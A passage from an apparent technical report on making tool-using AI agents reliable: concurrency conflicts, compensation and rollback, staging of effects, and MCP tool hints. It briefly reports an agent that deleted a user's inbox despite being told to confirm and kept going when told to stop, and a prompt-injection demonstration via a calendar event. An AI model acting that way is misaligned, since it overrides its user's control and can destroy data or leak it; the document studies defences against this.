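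Jiang and colleagues then gave one of the agents a small program that records changes to the page while the model reasons and cancels the action if it finds any. This prevented the failure in all 14 test cases, added less than 0.05 seconds per step, and shortened the gap from roughly 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds. If a price changes at random once a minute on average, the chance that it changes within the gap falls from 15% to 0.2%. A warning in the prompt to watch for page changes made no difference, as one would expect, since the model can't react to a change that comes after its input. Harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, can also cause the program to cancel an action.

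If the model rechecks by making another read call, the gap is as long as before, because the model then needs another step to write the action. At the 5 to 15 seconds per step that Jiang and colleagues give, rechecking 20 writes this way would add roughly two to five minutes, while rechecking with their program would add at most one second.

### A fresh read can be old too

Rechecking works only if the read returns the current state. Many services keep several copies of their data, and a write reaches one copy first and the others later. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* names cloud databases, customer records and notification systems as common examples.

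Suppose the refund the staff member made at 10:01 takes two minutes to reach the copy that `find_order` reads. An agent that rechecks at 10:02 will still find no refund and immediately pay the customer again. The same lag misleads agents that check for their own write after a timeout, but here every call has worked normally. Some services can read from the main copy on request, though the reply is usually slower. Otherwise, the service has to compare what the agent read with the current record when the write arrives.

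### Two agents and ten kettles

A shop has ten kettles in stock, and two agents each take an order for three. Each agent reads the stock count, subtracts three and writes back the result. The right-hand column shows what happens if the service gives every record a version number, increases it with each change, and rejects any write with an outdated number.

| Step | No version check | Version check |
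|---|---|---|
| Agent A reads the stock | 10 | 10, version 12 |
| Agent B reads the stock | 10 | 10, version 12 |
| Agent A writes 7 | Accepted | Accepted, now version 13 |
| Agent B writes 7 | Accepted | Rejected, because version 12 is out of date |
| Agent B's next step | None | It reads 7, version 13, and writes 4 |
| Stock on record | 7 | 4 |
| Kettles left after both orders | 4 | 4 |

Without the check, the shop can sell three kettles it doesn't have. Database engineers call this a lost update, because agent B's write erased agent A's. Idempotence doesn't prevent it, since "set the stock to 7" is already idempotent.

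This failure also happens outside invented shops. Anthropic had a team of agents build a compiler, a program that turns source code into code a computer can run. When the agents began compiling the Linux kernel with it, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. In a small experiment in *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents wrote to one shared record at the same time, and some of their work silently disappeared in all 20 trials.

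HTTP has long offered a way to check whether a record has changed before writing to it. As Khan describes, a server can send a label called an ETag with a record, and the client returns it in the `If-Match` header when it writes. This works only if the tool passes the ETag on. It is better to store the ETag in the harness than in the model's context, where it may be lost when the context is summarized.

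### Read again and decide again

A version conflict calls for a different response from a timeout. After a timeout, the harness can resend the stored request with its original key, because the request is still correct. After a version conflict, the request is wrong, because agent B calculated 7 from an outdated stock figure of 10. If the harness only fetches the new version number and attaches it to the old request, the service will accept the request, and the record will wrongly show 7 again.

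The agent therefore has to read the stock again and make a new decision. If agent A had sold nine kettles instead of three, only one would be left, and agent B would have to tell its customer so. The new decision is a new action, so it needs a new idempotency key.

STORM, a system described in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives coding agents the information they need for that decision. When it rejects a write, it returns the file's current content, the changes since the agent last read it, and a list of other files that have changed. It also briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work. Because the rejection includes the current content, the agent doesn't have to reread the file from a lagging copy, which might return the same old version.

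In an experiment where agents wrote the code for 16 software projects, teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents using STORM to prevent conflicts passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests. A single agent passed 66.4%, and teams whose members worked in separate copies and merged them afterward passed 63.8%. With two other models, STORM teams again beat teams using separate copies, but a single agent beat both, passing 75.3% against STORM's 70.5% with Qwen 3.6 Plus and 65.2% against 63.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

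For stock, a better-designed tool avoids the conflict. If each agent sends "subtract 3 if at least 3 are left", the record goes from 10 to 7 to 4, whichever request arrives first. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) includes conflicting writes in a catalogue of eight faults, and points out that operations which give the same result in either order can't conflict in this way. But a repeated request would subtract again, so this tool needs an idempotency key, whereas "set the stock to 7" needed a version number.

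### When nobody overwrites anything

A version number on a record protects only that record. Lyu and colleagues ran two agents on a live cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's services. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy of one service that later receives a small share of real traffic.

1. Agent A lists the services and finds three with the faulty version.
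2. Agent B reads which version its service uses, and gets the faulty one.
3. Agent B creates the canary with that version.
4. Agent A repairs the three services on its list, which doesn't include the canary.

Both agents reported success, but the canary was left with the faulty software. If agent A had finished before agent B started, agent B would have copied a repaired service. If agent B had finished first, agent A would have found the canary and repaired it. Engineers call a result serializable if it matches what the agents would have produced by running one after another in some order, and this result doesn't. A version check on each write would still have passed, because the two agents never wrote to the same object.

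To catch a write based on outdated information, the service has to check everything the agent's decision relied on. STORM compares the versions of all the files an agent has read. Khan's system logs each agent's reads and rejects a write if any of those records has changed. However, in Khan's main workload, the log captured only 26% of what the agents used in a single step, because much of it was already in their context. Counting reads from the whole session raises that share, but Khan still puts the true figure below 70%.

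### The cost of locks and restarts

The oldest remedy is a lock, which stops others from changing a record until the lock's holder has finished. A database holds a lock for milliseconds, but an agent may hold one for minutes while it reasons. Agents also tend to read many records before they change any, so they lock much more than they change. Two agents can then deadlock, with each waiting for something the other has locked. The software has to stop one of them, undo its work and start it again.

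Another method lets agents work freely, but before an agent finishes, it checks whether anything the agent read has changed. If so, the agent starts over. Lyu and colleagues ran the canary case under each method and under their own system, CoAgent.

| Method | Time | Canary correct? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes | Agent B waited for agent A |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No | The canary kept the faulty software |
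| Locks | 53.1 s | Yes | The agents deadlocked, and agent B started again |
| Check and restart | 63.7 s | Yes | Agent B discarded about 32 seconds of work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Yes | Agent B corrected one setting |

Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten pairs of tasks, ten times each. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. With locks, there were 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and the agents were only 1.04 times as fast as when they ran one after another. Restarting was 0.93 times as fast as running them one after another and used 83% more tokens. The pairs were chosen to conflict, so the 13% doesn't measure how often agents conflict in ordinary work. When conflicts are rare, restarts are rare too, and checking at the end adds little time and few tokens.

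Cursor, which makes a coding agent, had similar trouble with locks. Its agents held them too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Cursor found it simpler and more robust to let a write fail if the state had changed since the agent read it. In *AgentRoom* (2026), agents claim files before writing them, and the software refuses a claim on a file that another agent holds. The rest of the procedure is only advice in the prompt, and agents typically stop following it when a teammate stalls. Even so, they did better than agents with no coordination. A harness that uses locks should release them itself after a set time, and then reject late writes from the previous holder.

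### Telling the agent what changed

CoAgent relies on the model's ability to judge whether a change matters, which a database transaction lacks. The software ranks the agents before they start. When a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has read, the software adds the new value to the lower-ranked agent's input, and that agent corrects only the work that depended on the old value. In the canary case, agent B learned of the repair and changed the canary's software version with one command, 6.4 seconds after agent A's write. Notices go only from higher-ranked agents to lower-ranked ones, because two agents that kept reacting to each other's changes might never finish.

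Across the ten pairs, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another and used 15% more tokens. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. The trials used a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. A stronger model might make fewer such mistakes, but the method has no other safeguard against them.

CoAgent also requires a list of what each tool reads and writes, which nobody can produce in advance for a shell. It therefore gives agents no shell. Instead, a second agent builds specific tools on request. CoAgent stores a way to reverse most writes, in case they took effect in the wrong order. Payments and emails to outsiders can't be reversed, so it holds them back until every higher-ranked agent has finished. A low-ranked agent whose job is to issue refunds would spend much of its time waiting, as it would with locks.

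## Half-finished tasks and undoing what was done

A task can fail even when an agent works alone and every call succeeds. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that has to book a trip for at most €1,500. To save time, it books a flight for €900 and a hotel for €700 in parallel. Each price is within the budget, but together they come to €1,600. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller loses €900.

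A half-written letter is gone once the user deletes it, but the bookings of a half-finished trip stay in place until someone cancels them.

Cancelling may also be the wrong response. The agent had €600 left after buying the flight, so it could have kept the trip by booking a cheaper hotel. It would have been better to look up both prices before booking anything. Prices can change between the lookup and the booking, so it is safer to use holds. The airline and the hotel each reserve a place at a fixed price for a limited time, and the agent adds up the prices before it confirms either. Many services don't offer holds, though.

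### Why an agent can't simply roll back

If the flight and the hotel were two rows in one database, a program could change both in a single transaction, a group of changes that the database carries out completely or not at all. The changes become final only when the program commits the transaction. Until then, the database can restore the old values, and it normally hides the new ones from other users. If the total comes to €1,600, the program rolls the transaction back, and nobody else sees the bookings.

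The airline and the hotel probably use transactions too, but each company's transaction covers only its own database. By the time the agent receives a confirmation, the airline has committed the booking, and the harness cannot restore the old values in the airline's database. A transaction shared by both companies would create another problem, because the airline would have to keep the seat locked while the agent reasoned or waited for approval.

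Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, addressed the locking problem in databases, where long transactions hold up shorter ones. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and letting other work happen between the steps. The database guarantees that it will either complete every step or run compensating transactions to amend the part already done.

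Write *T*₁ to *Tₙ* for the steps and *C*₁ to *Cₙ* for their compensations. If the fourth step fails, the full sequence is

*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. An agent that has booked a hotel and then a transfer to that hotel should cancel the transfer first.

A compensation is a new action, so it leaves traces that a rollback doesn't. The customer's bank statement shows a payment and a refund, and the hotel may keep a fee and may have turned away another guest while the room was booked. The order of the steps also matters. An agent that books a cancellable hotel first and a non-refundable flight second can cancel the hotel if the flight is sold out or too expensive. If both bookings are non-refundable, neither order protects the customer if the second one fails.

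### Eight ways to end up in the wrong state

Trofimov and Novikov call a task safe if its lasting effects match how it ended. A completed task should have each of its effects exactly once, and an abandoned task should leave none. They list eight patterns that break this rule.

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | A payment times out, the agent repeats it, and the customer pays twice |
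| Missing committed effect | A payment times out, and the agent assumes it worked and closes the order, but nobody has paid |
| Orphaned compensation | A payment times out, and the agent sends a refund without checking that the payment happened |
| Uncompensated residue | The agent abandons a trip, but the non-refundable flight remains |
| Premature externalization | The agent sends a job offer before the manager has approved it, and the manager then refuses |
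| Contaminated speculation | One part of a task reserves a room and another sends out invitations naming it, and then the first part releases the room |
| Conflicting externalization | Two agents publish incompatible updates to the same document, each working from the same old version |
| Phantom compensation | The agent withdraws an offer, but a supplier has already acted on it |

The first three patterns cover the risky things an agent can do when it doesn't know whether a call took effect: repeat the call, rely on it, or undo it. The next three can arise within a single task even when every reply is clear, and the last two involve other agents or outsiders. Trofimov and Novikov don't claim the list is complete. It leaves out, for example, planning mistakes such as booking a hotel in the wrong city.

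An orphaned compensation, which reverses an action that never took effect, can look like caution. Suppose an agent's $40 charge times out and the customer cancels the order just afterward. The agent might send her $40 to be on the safe side, even though the charge may never have gone through.

| The agent's choice | The charge went through | The charge never happened |
|---|---|---|
| Send her $40 | She is even | She gains $40 |
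| Do nothing | She has paid $40 for a cancelled order | She is even |
| Ask the payment service to refund the charge if it exists | She is even | She is even |

Trofimov and Novikov count the blind refund as a fault even when the charge did go through, because the agent had no evidence that it had. The conditional refund is safe because the payment service, which has the record of the charge, decides whether to issue it. Their example doesn't cover the case where the original charge request is still on its way. The service would then find nothing to refund, and the charge would take effect afterward. To prevent this, the service would also have to reject the original request if it arrives later.

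With a phantom compensation, the undo itself works. Suppose the agent offers a supplier a contract and the supplier buys materials to fulfil it. The agent then withdraws the offer, but the supplier still has the materials. The harness has no record of the purchase and no tool to reverse it, so it can only prevent the problem by delaying the offer until the agent is sure of it. The invitations naming a released room are easier to deal with, because the harness sent them itself and can hold them back or send a correction.

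### Teaching agents to cancel

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to give agents an undo function. Patil and colleagues argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check it in advance, so an agent could act first and let the user reverse whatever looks wrong. For each action, either the developer supplies an undo or a language model writes one, though they admit that the model's version comes with no guarantee. Their system records whether an undo worked, so that the model is wrong about each action at most once. For actions without an undo, they limit the damage through permissions, for instance by letting the agent read email but not send it. They released the code for GoEX, but the paper gives no figures for how often the undo succeeds.

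*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of agents. In its example, a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne becomes five bookings (two flights, two hotels and a train), each paired with its cancellation. The system stores confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and the links between bookings outside the model, because the model might lose track of them in a long conversation. Separate checkers examine each step, and a serious failure triggers the cancellations.

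The experiments in *SagaLLM* provide little evidence about undoing real actions, because cancelling an entry in a plan that exists only as text always works, while an airline can refuse to cancel a real booking. Chang and Geng tested models from March 2025 on four planning problems. In one, a family has to get everyone home for Thanksgiving dinner, and one member's flight lands three hours late. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended, which the instructions prohibited. Storing such rules outside the conversation is a sensible remedy.

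Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, moved the undoing out of the model and into ordinary software, which logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC

1. repeats it, if the error looks temporary,
2. has a model look for another tool that could do the same job, and
3. if that fails too, goes backward through the log and runs the compensation for each completed call.

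RAC then adds a summary of the failure and the cancellations to the agent's input, so that the agent continues from the actual state of its bookings. To reverse a tool's action, RAC needs the name of the tool that undoes it and the details to pass on. To cancel a flight, for example, it calls `cancel_flight` with the confirmation number that `book_flight` returned. A developer can specify the reversing tool and its inputs in the agent's settings or in the original tool's MCP description. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to work them out.

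In one test, which resembles the trip, an agent has to book separate flights for three people. The third booking always fails, and the agent must then cancel the other two. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded.

| System | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0 | 0 |
| Agent with instructions on how to recover | 0 | 0 |
| SagaLLM | 1 | 0 |
| RAC | 2 | 0 |

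Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but none of them could reliably cancel two flights. Perera and colleagues suspect that the stronger model hallucinated. RAC also relied on a model to work out the compensations here. Having a developer supply them would remove one source of error, but the paper doesn't report results for this task with that setup.

Another test involves scheduling work on three machines that can break down permanently. With no limit on tokens or rounds of planning, SagaLLM replanned ten times, ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used 5 million tokens before it gave up. With real bookings, a loop like this could repeatedly cancel and rebook the same hotel. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it, so the original might behave differently. Still, a harness should limit how many compensations a task can run, just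 as it limits retries.

### Where compensation stops working

RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation for it. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because raising an error would block harmless tools, such as one that prints text. But a tool that sends email has no compensation either, so the rollback skips sent emails as if they were harmless. A developer can avoid this by marking each tool as harmless, reversible or irreversible.

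Even a successful compensation doesn't change what happened before it. If an agent charges a customer $40 twice and refunds the second charge, she is still short $40 until the refund arrives, and another of her payments may bounce in the meantime.

A compensation is a tool call, so it can fail like any other. If each cancellation independently succeeds 98% of the time, all five bookings in the Berlin trip can be cancelled only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). A cancellation can also time out, so compensations need idempotency keys as much as the original actions do. In RAC's pseudocode, the rollback stops at the first compensation that fails and sends the user an error. Any bookings it hasn't reached stay in place, so the user needs a list of them as well as the error message.

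Some ways of undoing an action also expire. If an agent books a hotel room with free cancellation until 6 p.m. and then waits overnight for a manager's approval, cancelling in the morning may cost the full price.

### Holding effects back until the end

Staging avoids the need to undo an action by holding its effect back until the whole task has passed its checks and can be completed. (This is unrelated to the staging environments in which developers test changes.) In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built a layer between the agent and its tools that handles each effect according to its type.

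| Type of effect | Example | When the agent makes the call | If the agent abandons the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A refundable hotel booking | Atomix makes the booking at once | Atomix cancels it |
| Bufferable | A change to a local file | Atomix stores the change | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | A confirmation email | Atomix holds the email and tells the agent that it is in a queue | Atomix discards it |

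After the agent makes its last call, Atomix closes the list of effects. It waits until no earlier task can still change anything the agent's task has read or written, then releases the effects it has held back. If another task has meanwhile changed something the agent read, Atomix abandons the agent's task instead.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with emails that should not be sent because the task is about to fail. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes of failure, including a broken tool, a timeout and out-of-date information.

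| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga (act at once, compensate after a failure) | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool assigned to the wrong type | 300 |

In a matching set of 500 trials where the email should go out, every method delivered every email, so Atomix didn't reach zero unwanted emails by blocking everything. Two older techniques also let no unwanted email through once programmers had written email-specific code for them. The benefit therefore comes from holding the email back, and Atomix makes that easier by requiring about 17 lines of code per tool instead of 30 or 50. But if a developer's code labels an irreversible tool as something else, Atomix never holds its calls, as the last row shows.

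Staging made less difference to whether tasks were finished when tools failed. Mohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the shop tasks from τ-bench and gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or leftovers. It completed 16 (53%) when it restored a checkpoint and tried again, and at most 7% with the other methods, including sagas. No usable service would fail nearly that often, so these figures compare the methods under stress and don't predict everyday performance.

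An agent can't use the result of an action that Atomix is still holding. This hardly matters for a confirmation at the end of a task, since the agent needs nothing back. But an agent negotiating a price has to send an offer to find out how the other side responds. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that acting early and compensating later may be the best option in such tasks. A developer can still limit the risk by restricting the agent to offers the company would honour.

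### Checking the effects together

Staging also lets a system check all of a task's effects before any of them becomes final. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that work with files and outside services. It applies the agent's file changes to a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real, and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each action draws on. It then checks all the effects together before it updates the real files and carries out the actions in the outbox.

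Some problems appear only when actions are considered together. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads log files that contain a secret API key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message for its colleagues. Each step is ordinary, but the message may reveal the key, perhaps in a reworded form that a filter wouldn't recognise. Cordon can trace the message back to the log. In another example, a clean-up command stays inside the folder where the agent may work but deletes an unusually large number of files. Cordon checks the full list of deletions while they exist only in the shadow copy, and discards them.

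Chen and colleagues tested an agent on 45 risky tasks, and without protection it carried out the harmful action in all of them. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, noticed five after the fact and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the kind of risk Cordon records, which builds up over several steps, so the perfect score shows that it works as intended but not how often it would help in practice. Cordon didn't lower the agent's scores on ordinary work, which were 90.0% with it and 87.5% without on τ-bench, and 100% both ways on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. When a person approved every risky task, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval.

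Cordon can stage only what passes through it. A command that contacted an outside service directly would bypass the outbox, so Cordon blocks network access for commands by default. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a similar rule for agents that analyse data, under which later steps may build only on updates that have passed a check.

### Restoring files and databases

Files are the easiest thing to restore because the harness can copy them before the agent starts. Many programmers use Git, which records versions of a project's files. Chen and colleagues compared Cordon with three ways of rolling back with Git after a failed step. They used five scripted failures, with three trials of each, and tested whether the task could continue after each rollback.

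| Method | Differences left over (median) | Task could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Discard Cordon's shadow copy | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset, then clean | 0 | 12 of 15 |

`git restore` and `git reset` put back the files that Git already tracks but leave the new ones that the agent created. `git clean` deletes those new files, along with any untracked files of the user's own. A developer who plans to undo an agent's work with Git can protect the user's untracked files by running the agent in a separate copy of the project. Even with `git clean`, the undo failed in the scenario where the agent had changed file permissions, because Git doesn't record them fully.

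GoEX can undo a database change in two ways. It can keep the transaction open until the user approves the result, which guarantees a clean rollback but may make other users wait. Or it can commit at once and have the model write a reverse operation, which avoids the wait, but the reverse can be wrong. Suppose an agent sets 40 support tickets to closed, and five of them were closed already. Reopening all 40 would wrongly reopen those five, so the correct reverse requires the old status of each ticket. GoEX tests the reverse operation on a small sample database that the model also writes, and the test will miss this mistake if no ticket in the sample was closed to begin with.

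Restoring a whole database from a snapshot undoes an agent's changes without needing a reverse operation, but it also erases everything other people have done since the snapshot, as happened when PocketOS restored its old backup. This makes snapshots a poor way to undo changes to a database that customers also use, though they work well when only the agent uses it.

### Interrupted halfway through a step

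A single call can also fail after changing some things but not others. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents recover from faults at different moments. They ran each task twice from the same starting state, once normally and once with a fault, and calculated the recovery rate only from tasks the agent had completed in the normal run. This separates an agent's general ability from its ability to recover.

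The main experiment ran two small Llama models on 12 tasks, with and without a lost acknowledgement. The agents completed 84% of the normal runs and recovered from the fault in 47% of those tasks. Sah and colleagues then tried two larger models. With a simple rule that repeats a failed call up to three times, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered in 21% of tasks and GLM-5.2 in 22%, compared with 43% for the Llama models. Because the rule repeats a call after any error, these figures mostly measure the rule and how each tool responds to a repeat, so they don't show that larger models have worse judgement. When Sah and colleagues made every tool recognise repeated requests, the two larger models together recovered in 97% of tasks.

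For four of the tasks, Sah and colleagues could also interrupt the call, either before it changed anything or partway through. The table shows how often the two larger models recovered.

| When the fault happens | Repeat the call | Repeat it with an idempotency key | Check first, then repeat if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
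| After the change, before the reply | 43% | 46% | 75% |

A simple retry works as well as any other recovery method if a task is interrupted before it changes anything, but nearly every method fails if the interruption comes partway through the changes. Li's proof that idempotency keys are enough applies only to services that resume an interrupted batch where it stopped, which these tools don't do.

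The 26% comes entirely from one task, switching users over to a new version of a service. There the check showed that the new version was already running, so the agent could go straight to the next step. In the other three tasks, checking didn't help. Git had left a lock file that blocked every further command, and the agent's recovery method had no step for removing it. A file upload had stopped in the middle, but the check detected only finished uploads. A database had created part of a table that its catalogue didn't list. An agent therefore needs a way to see the half-finished state and a permitted way to repair it. A tool developer can provide both, for example with one command that shows unfinished uploads and another that deletes them.

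Despite its name, UndoBench doesn't test undoing. Sah and colleagues left sagas out of the comparison because the tools had no registered compensations, and they say they didn't study faults during compensation. Mohammadi and colleagues did inject such faults, but their τ-bench results combine them with four other kinds of fault.

### What only the tools can provide

Trofimov and Novikov compared six existing systems, including RAC, Atomix and Cordon, with their list of eight patterns. None covers all eight, and none can control how outsiders react. The researchers also identified four guarantees that no harness can provide on its own if the tools only accept a request and return a result.

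| Guarantee | What the harness can do alone | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| It can always settle a task correctly after an unclear reply | Wait, or ask a person | A tool that recognises repeats or reports the outcome of an earlier request |
| Irreversible actions at different companies all happen or none do | Release them one by one and record which went through | Tools that can prepare an action and confirm it later |
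| Irreversible changes by different agents never conflict | Put its own agents' changes in order | A mediator that controls everyone's access to the shared record |
| Nobody acts on something the agent later withdraws | Delay the action | Control over who can see the action before it is final |

The second row matters most for the trip. If a task ends with two non-refundable payments, Atomix can hold both until everything else is ready, but must then release one before the other. If the second payment keeps failing, Atomix stops after a limited number of retries and records that the first was sent.

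If the tools can prepare an action, the harness first asks the airline and the hotel to reserve a place and promise to honour a later confirmation. It confirms both only when both have promised, and otherwise releases whatever it has reserved. In the example, it would add €900 and €700 and, because the total is over the budget, release both reservations at no cost.

A hold that expires is a weaker guarantee. If the harness confirms a flight, crashes, and restarts after the hotel's hold has run out, the traveller again has a flight and no room. Longer holds make this less likely, but the hotel can't sell the room while it is held, so it has a reason to keep holds short or charge for them.

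## Limits and warnings before an action runs

The harness can block an irreversible action before it starts. But a support agent is useless if the harness blocks `find_order` along with `refund_payment`, so the harness has to separate harmless calls from dangerous ones before executing them. It usually has to do this using only the tool's name and description, the arguments, and whatever the tool's developer has declared about the tool.

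### Four hints

The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. A blog post by the protocol's maintainers gives an example of how a client might use each hint.

| Hint | What it tells the client | Default | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | No | If yes, skip the confirmation request |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something instead of only adding | Yes | If yes, show a warning first |
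| `idempotentHint` | Whether the client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments | No | If yes, retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | Yes | If yes, check the output for planted instructions |

The defaults assume the worst. If the shop's developer sets no hints, a client that follows the defaults asks for confirmation before every `find_order`.

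The hints describe a tool, not a particular call, so a shell has the same hints whether it lists files or deletes them. Marking the shell as destructive is accurate but hardly helps, because the client then shows the same warning before every command.

Danger can also come from a combination of tools. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, receives text from strangers, and can send data out. Researchers demonstrated the risk with a calendar server, a tool for running code, and a calendar event containing malicious instructions. Once an open-world tool has run, a client can require approval for anything that sends data out. It has to track the whole session to do this, because the hints on `search_emails` don't indicate which other tools the agent has.

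### Using a hint that may be false

Nothing prevents a developer from marking a tool that deletes files as read-only. When the hints were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another reviewer, argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The specification's rule is a compromise. Clients must distrust hints from untrusted servers, but each client still decides how much weight to give them.

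A careful client loses nothing by following Hosmer's rule. The defaults are already the cautious values, so a hint can change such a client's behaviour only by making it less cautious, which is what a dishonest developer would want. The hints therefore help only when the client has another reason to trust the server, for example because the same company runs both. The maintainers admit that most clients trust a server because it has been installed.

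They also distinguish a hint from a contract. A hint informs a decision and is useful even if some servers get it wrong, while a contract has to be enforced. They argue that a feature that works only when the declaration is true belongs in the access controls or the software that runs the tool. A firewall, unlike a hint, can guarantee that a tool sends no data out. A client that skips confirmation because of `readOnlyHint` is therefore treating a hint as a contract, which is reasonable only if it has good grounds to trust the server.

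A company can also keep its own record of what it has approved. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) describes software that compares each call with such a record, which lists the tool's version, permissions, arguments and declared effects. In 45 invented cases, the software flagged all 35 faulty calls and none of the ten safe ones, in 0.18 milliseconds on average. Checking only the format of the arguments caught eight of the faulty calls. The software only returns a verdict, which the harness has to enforce, and it can't detect a change in a tool's code if the tool's declarations stay the same.

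### How many tools carry hints

To find out how developers use the hints, Trofimov and Novikov contacted every server with a web address in the official registry on 27 July 2026. They requested each server's list of tools without calling any. In all, 4,838 servers listed 98,291 tools, 45% of them from a single publisher that sets all four hints on every tool.

| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
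|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| A destructive setting that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The figure in the fourth row is low because `destructiveHint` applies only to tools that write. Developers set it on 65.8% of all tools, but they also marked most of those tools as read-only.

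Even a full set of hints doesn't show a harness whether a tool accepts an idempotency key, how to look up the outcome of an earlier call, or how to reverse that call. Software that needs this information has to add its own labels. *SPECMEM* (2026), another system that starts likely tool calls early, marks a write as safe to start early only if the system can hold back its effects or compensate for them, so an irreversible deletion has to wait even though it is idempotent.

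In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) found that hints were rarer. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from those that users install on their own computers through npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages. Only 195 of them started, and 58.8% of the 2,766 tools they offered had no hints.

Without the single large publisher, the 26.0% figure rises to 47.2%, which closes most of the gap with 58.8%. The remaining 12 points may reflect a real difference between hosted and locally installed servers, but they could also be chance. Each server in Afsar's sample had hints on either all of its tools or none, and the largest had 300 tools, almost 11% of the total, so that server alone could account for nearly all of the remaining gap. Among 24 well-known servers that Afsar tested the same way, 41.5% of tools had no hints, so people who use only popular servers will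 probably encounter hints more often.

### When the description doesn't match the code

Neither survey tested whether the hints were true. The closest evidence is about the descriptions that models read when choosing a tool. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their source code and found mismatches in 9.93% of them. Of the 2,214 servers, 35% had at least one mismatched tool.

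The researchers then checked by hand 200 of the model's verdicts that reported a mismatch and 200 that did not. Eight of the reported mismatches were wrong, and the model had missed five real ones in the other group. Because the model judged far more tools consistent than inconsistent, it probably missed more mismatches across all the tools than it wrongly reported, which would put the true share of inconsistent tools closer to 11% or 12%.

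The most common mismatch, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that overstated what the code could do. This can make a task fail without causing damage. About a quarter of the mismatches involved undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. One trading tool was described as requiring the user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders without asking. A client that relied on this description might leave out its own confirmation step, so trades would go through without anyone's approval.

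Software can also classify tools without relying on the developer's hints. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5 sort 120 tools by their names, descriptions and arguments, then comparing the results with human labels. Under a rule forbidding one type of action, such as deleting, the classifier would have missed 14% of the tools of that type. Referring doubtful tools to the user lowered this to 11% but raised the share of harmless tools that the rule would interrupt from 4% to 7%. Yan deliberately included many difficult tools, so the rates may be lower in ordinary use. But the people who labelled the tools hadn't seen the code either, so the 14% doesn't count errors caused by false descriptions.

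### Limits that other software enforces

Developers can also tell the model to be careful, but this doesn't guarantee it will be. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. The limits in the table work regardless of what the model writes, because the harness or the service enforces them.

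| Limit | A wrong action it stops | A wrong action it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Deleting a volume with a token meant for web domains | Refunding the wrong order with a token meant for refunds |
| Separate test and production accounts | Wiping the live database during a test | A mistake in a task that needs the live database |
| Delayed deletion | Permanent loss that someone notices in time | Loss that nobody notices until the delay is over |
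| Dry run | A clean-up that would delete 22 tables instead of two | A deletion of the expected size but of the wrong tables |
| Spending cap | A $4,000 refund for a $40 kettle | Many small refunds to the wrong people |
| Confirmation by a person | An action that looks wrong in the request | An action that looks reasonable |

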